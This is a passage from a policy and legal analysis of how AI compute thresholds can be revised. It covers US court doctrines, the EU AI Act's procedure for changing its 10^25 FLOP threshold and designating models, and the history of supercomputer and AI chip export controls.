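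The Court was much more deferential in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages, and a lower court wanted further study of the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, telling judges to defer to an agency's technical choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The case concerned environmental reviews, so it does not directly govern a threshold rule, but an agency would certainly cite it. *Ohio* does not directly contradict it, because an agency has wide freedom in how it answers a hard technical question but risks losing in court if judges decide that it ignored one.

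### Why the exact number is fairly safe

Courts know that any numerical threshold will look somewhat arbitrary. Nobody could prove that 10^26 FLOP is right and 1.1 × 10^26 is wrong. *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001) concerned the percentages that decided when telephone companies could price more freely. The federal appeals court in Washington asked whether the agency's numbers were reasonable, "not whether its numbers are precisely right". The Supreme Court also held, in a 1983 case about nuclear waste, that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the limits of scientific knowledge.

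This should help an agency choosing among estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 2× to 50× a year. It could adopt 5× if it explained which evidence it trusted and why. A developer challenging that choice would have to show that it was unreasonable, and a rival estimate alone would not be enough.

Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide the extent of an agency's power for themselves, without deferring to the agency. If a court finds the agency's reasoning inadequate, the agency can gather more evidence and may adopt the same threshold again. But if the court finds that the statute doesn't allow a capability test, more evidence won't help, and only Congress can grant that power.

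A court can still strike down a threshold if the evidence behind it is out of date. The FCC once barred any cable company from serving more than 30% of the country's subscribers. The appeals court in Washington rejected that limit in 2001, and the FCC later adopted the same figure again. In 2009, in *Comcast v. FCC*, the court threw it out because the agency's analysis had not kept up with the market and did not properly account for competition from satellite television. An AI agency that finished a rule with two-year-old data could face the same objection, so it would be wise to recheck its main estimates shortly before publication.

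### Old rules and new challengers

A rule that survives its first lawsuits can now be challenged years later. The usual deadline for suing over a federal regulation is six years, which most appeals courts used to count from the date of publication. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the six years begin only when the rule first injures the plaintiff. The plaintiff, a shop that opened in 2018, had sued in 2021 over a 2011 rule on debit card fees. In August 2025 a federal judge in North Dakota agreed with the shop that the Federal Reserve had included costs the statute did not allow, but he left the rule in force during the appeal.

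AI thresholds are unusually exposed to such suits because new developers keep crossing them. If an agency set a threshold in 2028 and a company founded in 2033 trained its first covered model in 2035, the company could probably challenge the threshold until 2041 under the reasoning in *Corner Post*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson said in dissent that there was now effectively no time limit on direct challenges to regulations.

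The practical effect is probably smaller than this suggests. Courts normally judge an agency's reasoning on the evidence it had at the time, so the company could not win just by showing that the number had become outdated. It would have to find a flaw in the original rule, most likely a lack of authority. A company that thinks the threshold is outdated can petition the agency to revise it, but courts review refusals very deferentially. Frequent revisions would also replace old rules before many late challengers sued, although each revision could be challenged.

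Congress can solve the timing problem when it writes an AI statute by starting the deadline for legal challenges at a rule's publication. Some laws already do this. The Clean Air Act, for example, usually allows 60 days from publication to challenge a national rule. In *Corner Post*, the Supreme Court interpreted the general six-year deadline, and Congress remains free to set a different one.

### Narrow and broad grants

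These doctrines create a tradeoff for people who draft AI laws. A law that lets an agency change only the compute figure is easy to defend in court but works poorly for distilled models. Letting the agency choose the measure as well works better for those models but gives opponents more to challenge.

| Power that Congress grants | Can the agency reach a dangerous distilled model? | Main legal risk |
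|---|---|---|
| Change the compute figure | Only by lowering it for every model | A poor explanation of the new figure |
| Choose technical measures that serve a stated purpose | Yes | A court may find that an unexpected new measure raises a major question |
| Define "frontier model" without further guidance | Perhaps | Major questions, and nondelegation if the Court adopts a stricter test |

Other court doctrines place a moderate limit on revisions. The nondelegation doctrine contributes little to it, since no federal statute has failed the test since 1935 and the Supreme Court declined to tighten it in 2025. The major questions doctrine is a more serious constraint, mainly for an agency that makes a large and unexpected change under a law that imposes heavy duties.

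A court that strikes down a statute for excessive delegation takes away the agency's whole power to revise, whereas applying the major questions doctrine only narrows the court's reading of the statute. If the bureau in the licensing example lost its capability test, it would normally keep its compute threshold and the power to update it, which is all that a narrow grant would have provided. A broad grant with a clear purpose therefore seems legally safer than its critics suggest, though the agency could spend a year or two in court establishing the grant's limits.

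The stronger objection to a broad grant of authority is that it reduces democratic control. Legislators can keep more control by naming the dangers they want covered and listing the measures the agency may use, including some it does not need yet, such as capability tests. The list would also give the agency the clear authorization a court might later demand, but it cannot include measures nobody has thought of yet.

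## How does the European Union change a threshold in the AI Act?

The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold without new legislation. The steps with a set length take about four and a half months, or seven and a half if Parliament or the Council asks for more time. France called for an update in January 2025, but the consolidated text of the Act, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, still has the original number, and no later act appears to have changed it.

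### Delegated acts and implementing acts

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, gives the Commission two ways to make rules under an existing law. Under Article 290, a law can let the Commission amend or supplement its non-essential elements by delegated act. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power. Because a delegated act changes or adds to what Parliament and the Council wrote, those two bodies supervise it and can block a particular act or revoke the power.

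Article 291 covers implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law without changing its content. Because member states are normally responsible for applying EU law, they supervise the Commission's use of this power through committees of national officials. Regulation 182/2011 sets the rules for this system, known as comitology. Under the stricter version, the examination procedure, the committee votes on the Commission's draft by qualified majority (at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population). The Commission must adopt a draft that the committee approves. If the committee rejects a draft, the Commission cannot adopt it but can revise it or go to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt the draft, except in some fields, such as the protection of human health.

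The AI Act uses both implementing and delegated acts. The Commission uses an implementing act to set the detailed procedure for fining model developers, for example, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to a similar draft about AI systems. But under Article 51(3), the Commission changes the compute threshold by delegated act, so no committee of member states votes on the number. The Commission has to consult national experts, but it could adopt a new threshold even if most of them disliked it.

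### From draft to binding number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article's examples of developments that might require an amendment are better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Article 97 sets out the procedure, and its current text is on the European Commission's *Article 97* page.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state. Under a 2016 agreement between the Commission, Parliament and the Council, the experts see the draft, and see it again if the Commission changes its substance. The consultation has no minimum length. The Commission also normally posts the draft online for four weeks of public feedback. It should take the comments seriously, but unlike an American agency, it doesn't have to answer each material comment.

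Once the Commission adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either of them can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, not just of those voting, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can amend the act, so if the Commission chose 10^26 and Parliament wanted 3 × 10^25, Parliament could only accept or reject 10^26. The act can go ahead before the period ends if both say they won't object. The Commission then publishes the act in the EU's Official Journal, and it takes effect 20 days later unless the act specifies another date.

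| Step | Usual length |
|---|---|
| Drafting and consultation of national experts | No set length |
| Public feedback on the draft | Four weeks |
| Adoption by the Commission | No set length |
| Period for objections | Three months, or six if extended |
| Publication and entry into force | About three weeks |

If the right threshold changes by a factor of 3 each year, it would change by a factor of about 1.5 during the steps with a set length, or 2 with the extension. This is a much smaller error than an ordinary American rulemaking would produce. The comparison slightly understates the EU's error because it leaves out the time the Commission spends drafting, which has no limit.

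Article 97 lacks the urgency procedure found in some EU laws, under which a delegated act applies at once and lapses if Parliament or the Council objects. In an emergency, the Commission would have to ask both institutions to clear the act early or deal with the dangerous model individually.

The power to change a threshold lasts five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but a threshold already in force would stay in force.

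### Is the number an essential element?

The main legal limit is that a delegated act cannot change the essential elements of a law. The Court of Justice began defining these elements in *Köster* (1970), a case about grain export licences. It held that the legislature must settle them itself but can leave the details to others. In *Germany v Commission* (1992), a case about penalties for farmers who made false subsidy claims, the Court limited essential elements to provisions that give concrete shape to the fundamental guidelines of a policy. The penalties didn't qualify, so the Commission could set them.

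The Court was stricter in *Parliament v Council* (2012). The Council had used an executive power to adopt rules that let border guards on sea patrols stop and search ships and take the people on board to countries outside the EU. The Court annulled the rules because they required political choices between competing interests and could seriously interfere with fundamental rights.

The limit in a dispute over car emissions is a closer parallel to a compute threshold. EU law limited new diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. When the Commission introduced road tests in 2016, it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the limit in those tests at first, and 1.5 times later. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. In 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled that the limit was an essential element and that the Commission's power to adapt the tests did not allow it to loosen the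 limit. The Court of Justice set this judgment aside in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue, so whether the Commission could loosen the limit remains an open question.

The Commission would be in a stronger legal position with the AI Act, because Article 51(3) explicitly lets it amend the threshold. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls 10^25 FLOP an "initial threshold" and says it should change over time. Parliament and the Council can hardly have thought the figure essential if they told the Commission to keep it up to date. Raising it to 10^26 should therefore survive a legal challenge, but raising it to 10^29 might not. That would leave the category of models with systemic risk empty, and the decision to have such a category is surely essential.

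It is less clear whether the Commission could drop compute altogether. Article 51(3) lets it amend thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators, and the recital refers to adding capability measures to the compute threshold. The most natural reading is that the Commission can add a capability test but cannot abolish the compute threshold. Amending the threshold and supplementing it with a capability test may also need separate legal treatment. In *Parliament v Commission* (2016), a case about funding for transport projects, the Court held that amending a law and supplementing it are different powers, and that the Commission must make clear which one it is using.

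A new measure would also have to serve the AI Act's purpose. Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, challenged a delegated act on energy labels because it based the ratings on tests with an empty dust container. The parent law required labels to reflect energy consumption during use, and the General Court annulled the delegated act in 2018. A court might likewise annul a delegated act that relied on a benchmark developers could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to a model's real capabilities.

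EU judges otherwise give the Commission wide discretion over complex technical questions and look for manifest errors. In 2022 the General Court found such an error and annulled the classification of certain titanium dioxide powders as a suspected carcinogen, because the experts behind it had overlooked how the particles clump together when calculating how badly the dust had overloaded rats' lungs. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2025. An estimate of algorithmic progress that left out post-training could be open to a similar challenge. But anyone challenging a new threshold directly has only about two months after its publication to sue, far less than the general American rule allows.

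### A category that moves with the frontier

The AI Act gives the European Commission some guidance on whether to raise or lower the threshold. A model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says it does not interpret this as a fixed level of capability. An unchanged model that was among the best in 2024 could therefore drop out of the category by 2027.

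Under this definition, the threshold should rise as the leading developers use more training compute. Efficiency gains that all developers share would not justify lowering it, because the leading models would improve too. The definition answers much of the question that American law leaves open, but it will not satisfy people who want the law to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability.

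The threshold could also rise too far. Raising it to 10^26 might remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, although some of them may exceed 10^26 under the EU's broader method of counting compute.

In principle, a model below the threshold still belongs in the category if its capabilities are high enough. But until the Commission adopts a delegated act with other indicators, compute triggers a developer's duty to report its model.

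### Exceptions for single models

The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes how developers and the Commission can make an exception for a single model. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP, or will cross it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. Since developers plan large training runs well ahead, the notice will often be due before training has finished. The developer can then argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

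If a developer argues that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, the European Commission expects it to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, with evidence such as actual or predicted benchmark results. The burden of proof is on the developer. Safety measures don't count, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses a risk that the developer has to manage. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a much better case than one whose model used 2 × 10^26.

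This right partly makes up for a threshold that is too low, but it is slow. The duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's argument, and neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for its decision. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer has to notify it again when the facts change substantially. The Commission could manage a few of these cases a year, but with dozens of models above the threshold, changing the number would save it a lot of work.

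For models below the threshold, the Commission can make a designation. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* page reproduces, lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
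- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

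Designation works well for distilled models, which are hard to regulate under American law. If a developer used distillation to make a dangerous model with only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission could designate that model without regulating harmless models of the same size. The developer's duties would begin when the Commission informed it of the decision. The developer could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

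Finding the right models is difficult. Developers don't have to report models below the threshold, so the Commission must learn about them from public tests, the scientific panel or its own enquiries. It then has to justify each decision separately.

The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2, 2025. It must also publish and update a list of all models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a list or announced any designation. If it has designated a model privately, outsiders cannot tell how it applied the criteria.

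### The July 2025 guidelines

The Commission can change a compute figure quickly when the figure is not in the AI Act itself. The Act defines a general-purpose model in words, as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers needed something easier to check, so in April 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a compute figure of 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines of July 18 used 10^23. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's briefing that compares the two versions, lists the higher figure among the main changes.

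The Commission based the increase on the compute used to train models with about a billion parameters, because Recital 98 suggests that models with at least that many, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. Some of its first examples used less than 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission decided these were unrepresentative because they were research models from universities and nonprofits. The eight models in the final version range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

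The revision took less than three months from consultation to publication and raised the figure tenfold. The Commission could move this fast because the guidelines don't bind developers. Parliament and the Council had no right to object, and the Commission has said it will review the guidelines when the technology or the market requires it. The figure is only indicative, and it applies only to models that can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, while a very versatile model trained with less than 10^23 could be.

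The Commission can use guidelines to specify what counts towards the 10^25 threshold, but not to change the threshold itself. The Commission says developers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It does not have to count compute used for failed experiments, safety tests or generating publicly available data.

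The most important exclusion lets a developer who distills a large parent model into a smaller copy leave out the compute used to train the parent. If the parent took 10^26 FLOP and the copy took 3 × 10^24, the copy stays below the threshold unless generating its private training data took another 7 × 10^24. The Commission has said that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. Removing this one would bring many small models into the category without a delegated act, but a developer could argue in court that training the parent was not part of training the copy.

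Developers can also use estimates, as long as they believe them to be accurate within 30%. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP might have taken 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. This uncertainty is small compared with annual changes of 3× or more in the appropriate threshold, but it makes arguments about fine adjustments rather pointless.

### The review of 10^25

Pressure to change the threshold began before it applied to anyone. In a January 2025 document, the French government wanted the Commission to update the threshold, along with the other criteria and indicators, by August 2, 2025, when the duties for models with systemic risk took effect. The regulatory news service MLex reported on the document in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025).

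In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that it said had cost far less to train than its rivals. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that this had prompted discussions about the European rules. In February, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that reinforcement learning and more efficient training were making compute a less reliable way to identify the riskiest models, and that the search for alternative criteria had begun. These developments suggested that a powerful model might need less compute than the drafters had assumed, which did not support raising the threshold.

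Even so, most of the public pressure was for an increase. In July 2025, a group of independent experts called for a higher compute threshold, according to MLex (2025). They had worked on the risk chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act, so they were not obvious opponents of regulation. They also wanted many more staff for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Perhaps they thought a small office would do better to concentrate on fewer developers.

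Later that month, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies, presumably including Mistral, the leading French developer. The Commission planned to brief member states on September 18 at a meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives advise on how to apply the Act. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plan to simplify EU digital law. The content of that briefing has not become public.

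In October the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six reports on general-purpose models. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists their subjects, including training compute thresholds, safety benchmarks, a model's reach and ways to identify high-impact capabilities. By then the Commission had studies on most of the questions a delegated act would have to answer.

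In early 2026, the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to a summary of an internal note in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The implementing act on enforcement procedure came first, and the criteria for systemic risk were among the items that the Commission had "de-prioritised". Putting enforcement first makes sense, but the other two choices fit together badly, because the delayed criteria might eventually replace the threshold under review.

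By April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although experts and national governments had asked for one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break the rules, and it began enforcement with the threshold that legislators had chosen in 2023.

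### Why the threshold has not moved

The legal procedure cannot explain most of the delay. More than 22 months have passed since France's request became public, almost three times as long as the fixed-length steps would take even with an extended objection period. If the Commission had published a draft soon after the Joint Research Centre's reports, it could have had a new threshold in force before enforcement began.

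The EU also amended the AI Act by full legislation during this time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which mainly delays and simplifies other parts of the Act, and Parliament and the Council agreed to it in less than eight months. The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but nothing between them, so Articles 51 and 52 stay the same. It amends Article 97 only to add two powers on unrelated matters. The Commission's power over the threshold, the three-month objection period and the possible extension are unchanged.

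Legislators may have left 10^25 alone because the Commission could change it itself, and the Commission had wanted to keep the two subjects apart, so the omission doesn't prove that they were happy with the number. But the speed of the Omnibus shows that the institutions can act quickly when a deadline forces them to. Without the Omnibus, the rules for high-risk AI systems would have started to apply in August 2026, before the technical standards were ready, whereas keeping the same threshold would have had no comparable consequence.

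The law contributes to the delay by setting no date for a review of the compute threshold. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Commission must check every year whether the Act's list of high-risk uses needs to change. It only has to act on the compute threshold "when necessary", and it decides when that is.

A court could in theory force the Commission to act. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court found that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt a delegated act on chemicals that disrupt hormones. The court rejected the Commission's argument that it first needed to assess the economic impact. But the chemicals law had set a deadline of December 2013, which made the breach easy to prove. A government that sued over the compute threshold would have to show that an update had become necessary, and the Commission could point to genuine scientific disagreement.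 Even if the government won, the update might be slow, since the Commission did not adopt the chemicals criteria until September 2017.

The Commission has some good reasons to wait. The governments that want a change want a higher threshold, while efficiency gains give some reason for a lower one, and the Commission would have to defend its choice to both Parliament and the Council. Developers had also spent a year preparing for 10^25, and a change just before enforcement would have disrupted their plans. The Commission may reasonably think that rebuttals and designations can correct the worst mistakes in the meantime, although it has shown no public sign of using them.

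The Commission had these reasons to delay, but the law did not require it to. The EU's indecision about what the threshold should do seems to be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a quick way to change it. Even if the Commission published a draft in early December 2026, the new threshold would probably not bind developers before late April 2027, unless Parliament and the Council both cleared it early.

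## What happened when export controls had to track faster computers?

The US Commerce Department has been revising legal limits on computing power since the early 1990s, first for supercomputers and later for AI chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can skip the notice-and-comment procedure that slows other agencies. The bureau raised its supercomputer threshold about every 16 months, but this helped little once the unit of measurement no longer distinguished dangerous machines from ordinary ones. It has undone rules on AI chips about as quickly as it wrote them.

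### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

Governments can use powerful computers to design weapons, simulate nuclear explosions and break codes, so the United States requires a licence to export them to some countries. From the early 1990s, whether a computer needed a licence depended on its speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The thresholds in AI law are based on total computation instead.

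*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), traces the changes in these controls. In 1992 the department defined a supercomputer as a machine of 195 MTOPS. An official of the Bureau of Export Administration, as the bureau was called until 2002, told Congress that many personal computers were faster than that by late 1997.

In January 1996 the department began sorting countries into tiers by risk. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers there could buy computers of up to 2,000 MTOPS without a licence, and civilian buyers up to 7,000. The table shows the civilian threshold until August 2000, when the department merged it with the military one.

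| Date | Threshold | Months since the last change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS (all supercomputers) | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS (all supercomputers) | |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 23 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 42 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 6 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 12 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | 51 |

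Between February 1994 and January 2002, the average interval between revisions was just under 16 months, or 21 months if the change of unit in 2006 counts as a revision. The pace was very uneven, with no increase for three and a half years after January 1996 and then four in 18 months. Those four followed the Clinton administration's promise in July 1999 to review the policy every six months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) repeats that promise.

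Even this agency could not always set its own threshold. The United States still wanted 2,000 MTOPS when the threshold rose to 1,500, according to the Federal Register (1994) notice of the increase, but Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, had not agreed.

### Did the threshold keep up with processors?

The official who testified in 1997 used the rule that chips double in capability every 18 months, which is about 1.6× a year. At that rate, processors improved by a factor of 1.8 in an average interval between revisions, which is a tolerable error, and by a factor of five during the 42-month gap. *High Performance Computers*, a Commerce Department account from the 1990s, says the policy was meant to stay effective for 18 to 24 months, so the 1996 threshold lasted about twice as long as planned.

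The official put the best small chips at 1,300 MTOPS in late 1997. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the industry expected a mass-market chip of 6,100 MTOPS by autumn 2000, which is 4.7 times as fast. The threshold rose by a factor of 4 over the same period.

From 1996 to 2002 the threshold rose 27×, while a chip whose speed doubled every 18 months would have become 16× faster. The threshold could rise faster than chip speeds because ordinary servers were using more chips. The administration chose 28,000 MTOPS in 2000 because it expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. The 2002 threshold of 190,000 MTOPS matched a popular server design with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

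A compute threshold for AI would become outdated much faster. If an agency revised it every 16 months and the right number changed by 3× to 5× a year, it would be off by a factor of four to eight by each revision.

The supercomputer revisions were also politically easier than many AI revisions would be. Each increase in the threshold relaxed the controls, so exporters welcomed it and nobody took on a new duty. Lowering a compute threshold to keep up with better algorithms would extend the law to developers it did not cover before, who would have reason to resist.

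Frequent revision also caused clerical errors. The rules used different MTOPS figures for different purposes. One provision on processing licence applications still used 500 MTOPS long after the main controls had moved to higher thresholds, because officials "repeatedly overlooked" it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

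### The waiting period

In 1997 investigators learned that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military research institute. Congress responded that November by tightening export controls on computers in the defence authorization act for 1998. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* describes this as the first tightening of these controls in recent history.

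Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a machine of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy, State or the arms control agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but the change took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report. The report had to cover the availability of similar computers abroad, their possible military uses and the effect of those uses on national security.

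At the speed chips were improving, a 180-day wait put a threshold off by about 26%. In the May 2000 House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000), Ike Skelton, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, pointed out that the wait took up six months of an 18-month doubling period. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from California, complained that the rules treated Sony's PlayStation 2 as a supercomputer. She wanted a 30-day wait, arguing that computers should not face a longer review than tanks and missiles. Congress settled on 60 days that October, and Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* shows that days after a final adjournment did not count.

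The wait applied to the notification level but not to the separate licence threshold, which the administration could raise at once, so exporters had to follow two limits that changed at different times. In October 2000 the licence threshold for third-tier countries rose to 28,000 MTOPS, but exporters still had to give notice of sales above 12,500 until February 26, 2001. By then President Clinton had already reported a further increase to 85,000, which took effect under the shorter wait on March 20, after the notification level had been 28,000 for 22 days.

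### What GAO criticised

GAO thought the administration was assessing the wrong thing. The law required the president to assess what foreign governments could do with faster computers, but his reports mostly discussed which machines would soon be on sale. GAO counted 172 known military uses for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The August 2000 report addressed 22 of them and did not explain how any would affect American security. Researchers had found 47 of the 172 running on machines between the old threshold of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one of 28,000.

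The auditors made much the same complaint about two later changes. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the threshold set in the new unit still did not fully meet the law's requirements.

The administration replied that a limit on widely available machines protects nobody. The Commerce official had told Congress in 1997, "We cannot control the uncontrollable." The department believed that below 7,000 MTOPS, computer speed made little difference to weapons design, and that a threshold low enough to cover the machines designers used would also have covered the PCs in local shops.

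Both positions have some merit. An unenforceable threshold is useless, but a computer isn't harmless just because it is available, and Congress had asked for an assessment of the harm. The same disagreement arises over whether an AI threshold should change as the most advanced models improve or stay tied to a fixed level of danger.

### When MTOPS stopped working

More seriously, a buyer could get around the threshold by linking uncontrolled computers together. By 1999 people had used readily available parts to build such clusters with a combined speed of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold the president announced the following year. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a third-tier country.

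Clusters were harder to operate than a single supercomputer and suited some tasks better than others. But GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective and that raising the threshold would not help. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

MTOPS ratings were also inaccurate for individual machines. They depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor and memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. The formula also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips did well for video and sound but which added little to scientific computing. MTOPS could therefore understate the advantage of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction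 to many numbers at once and were especially useful for weapons research.

The government knew about these weaknesses by 1995, when a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls. By early 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and a Washington think tank had all recommended abandoning it. That January, President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. MTOPS remained in use for another five years.

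The agency could change the threshold number in weeks, but it took more than a decade to change the unit of measurement, partly because every alternative had problems. Counting processors required a definition of a processor, and including memory or connection speeds required companies to disclose more trade secrets. When GAO recommended a panel of experts in 2000, Commerce and Defense said they were already studying the question but gave GAO no evidence that they were.

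International agreement also took time. In April 2005, the United States proposed a replacement for MTOPS to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls. The group accepted it in December, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added it to its rules on April 24, 2006. McLoughlin and Fergusson had thought that Congress might need to approve the switch, because the 1997 law was written in MTOPS. The letter in the bureau's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) shows that President Bush simply used the new unit in the report that the law required.

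The new formula counts only arithmetic on long, 64-bit numbers, and multiplies a machine's peak speed by a weight:

score = weight × peak speed in trillions of operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, so a vector machine reached the 0.75 threshold at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a cluster of ordinary processors did not reach it until 2.5 trillion. The bureau had stopped trying to control most clusters, which China was already building, and focused on specialised machines it could still keep from other countries.

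*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses this history as a warning about AI definitions, and describes the controls in the last years of MTOPS as "ineffective at best". Clusters made MTOPS a poor measure of the computing power available to users, and distillation and reasoning models could similarly make training compute a poor measure of AI capability. A regulator could then miss capable models even if it updated the 10^26-operation threshold every six months.

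### Why the bureau can move fast

The bureau took nine days to turn President Clinton's announcement of January 10, 2001 into a binding rule. Its October 2000 rule came ten weeks after that change was announced and applied on the day of publication. The bureau issued both rules without proposing them first. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for military and foreign affairs, because Congress had let the main export control statute expire in 1994 and presidents were using emergency powers to keep the controls in force.

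Congress gave the bureau a permanent statute in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1762 of that act exempts the bureau's work under it from notice and comment and from the ordinary provisions for judicial review. A company therefore cannot ask a court to strike down a chip threshold as arbitrary, the argument developers would most likely make against a domestic compute threshold.

Companies can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or that the bureau plainly exceeded its powers, but they seldom win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing company argued that the department could not restrict exports to it over alleged human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the restriction because the company had not shown, as it needed to, that the department had violated a clear and specific prohibition in the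 statute.

A company that wanted to publish software or model weights might have better prospects under the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court in California ruled that export controls on encryption code violated free speech. The court later withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the controls.

The bureau can also tell a company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, which is faster than making a rule. This is rather like the European Commission's power to designate a single AI model, except that the letter takes effect at once and the bureau does not have to publish it.

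### AI chips just under the limit

On October 7, 2022, the bureau restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Under the main test, a chip was restricted if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing power. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

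About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did not need a licence. It had the same processing power as the A100 but slower connections, at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later made a similar version of its more powerful H100, called the H800. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower connections were not enough to prevent serious AI work.

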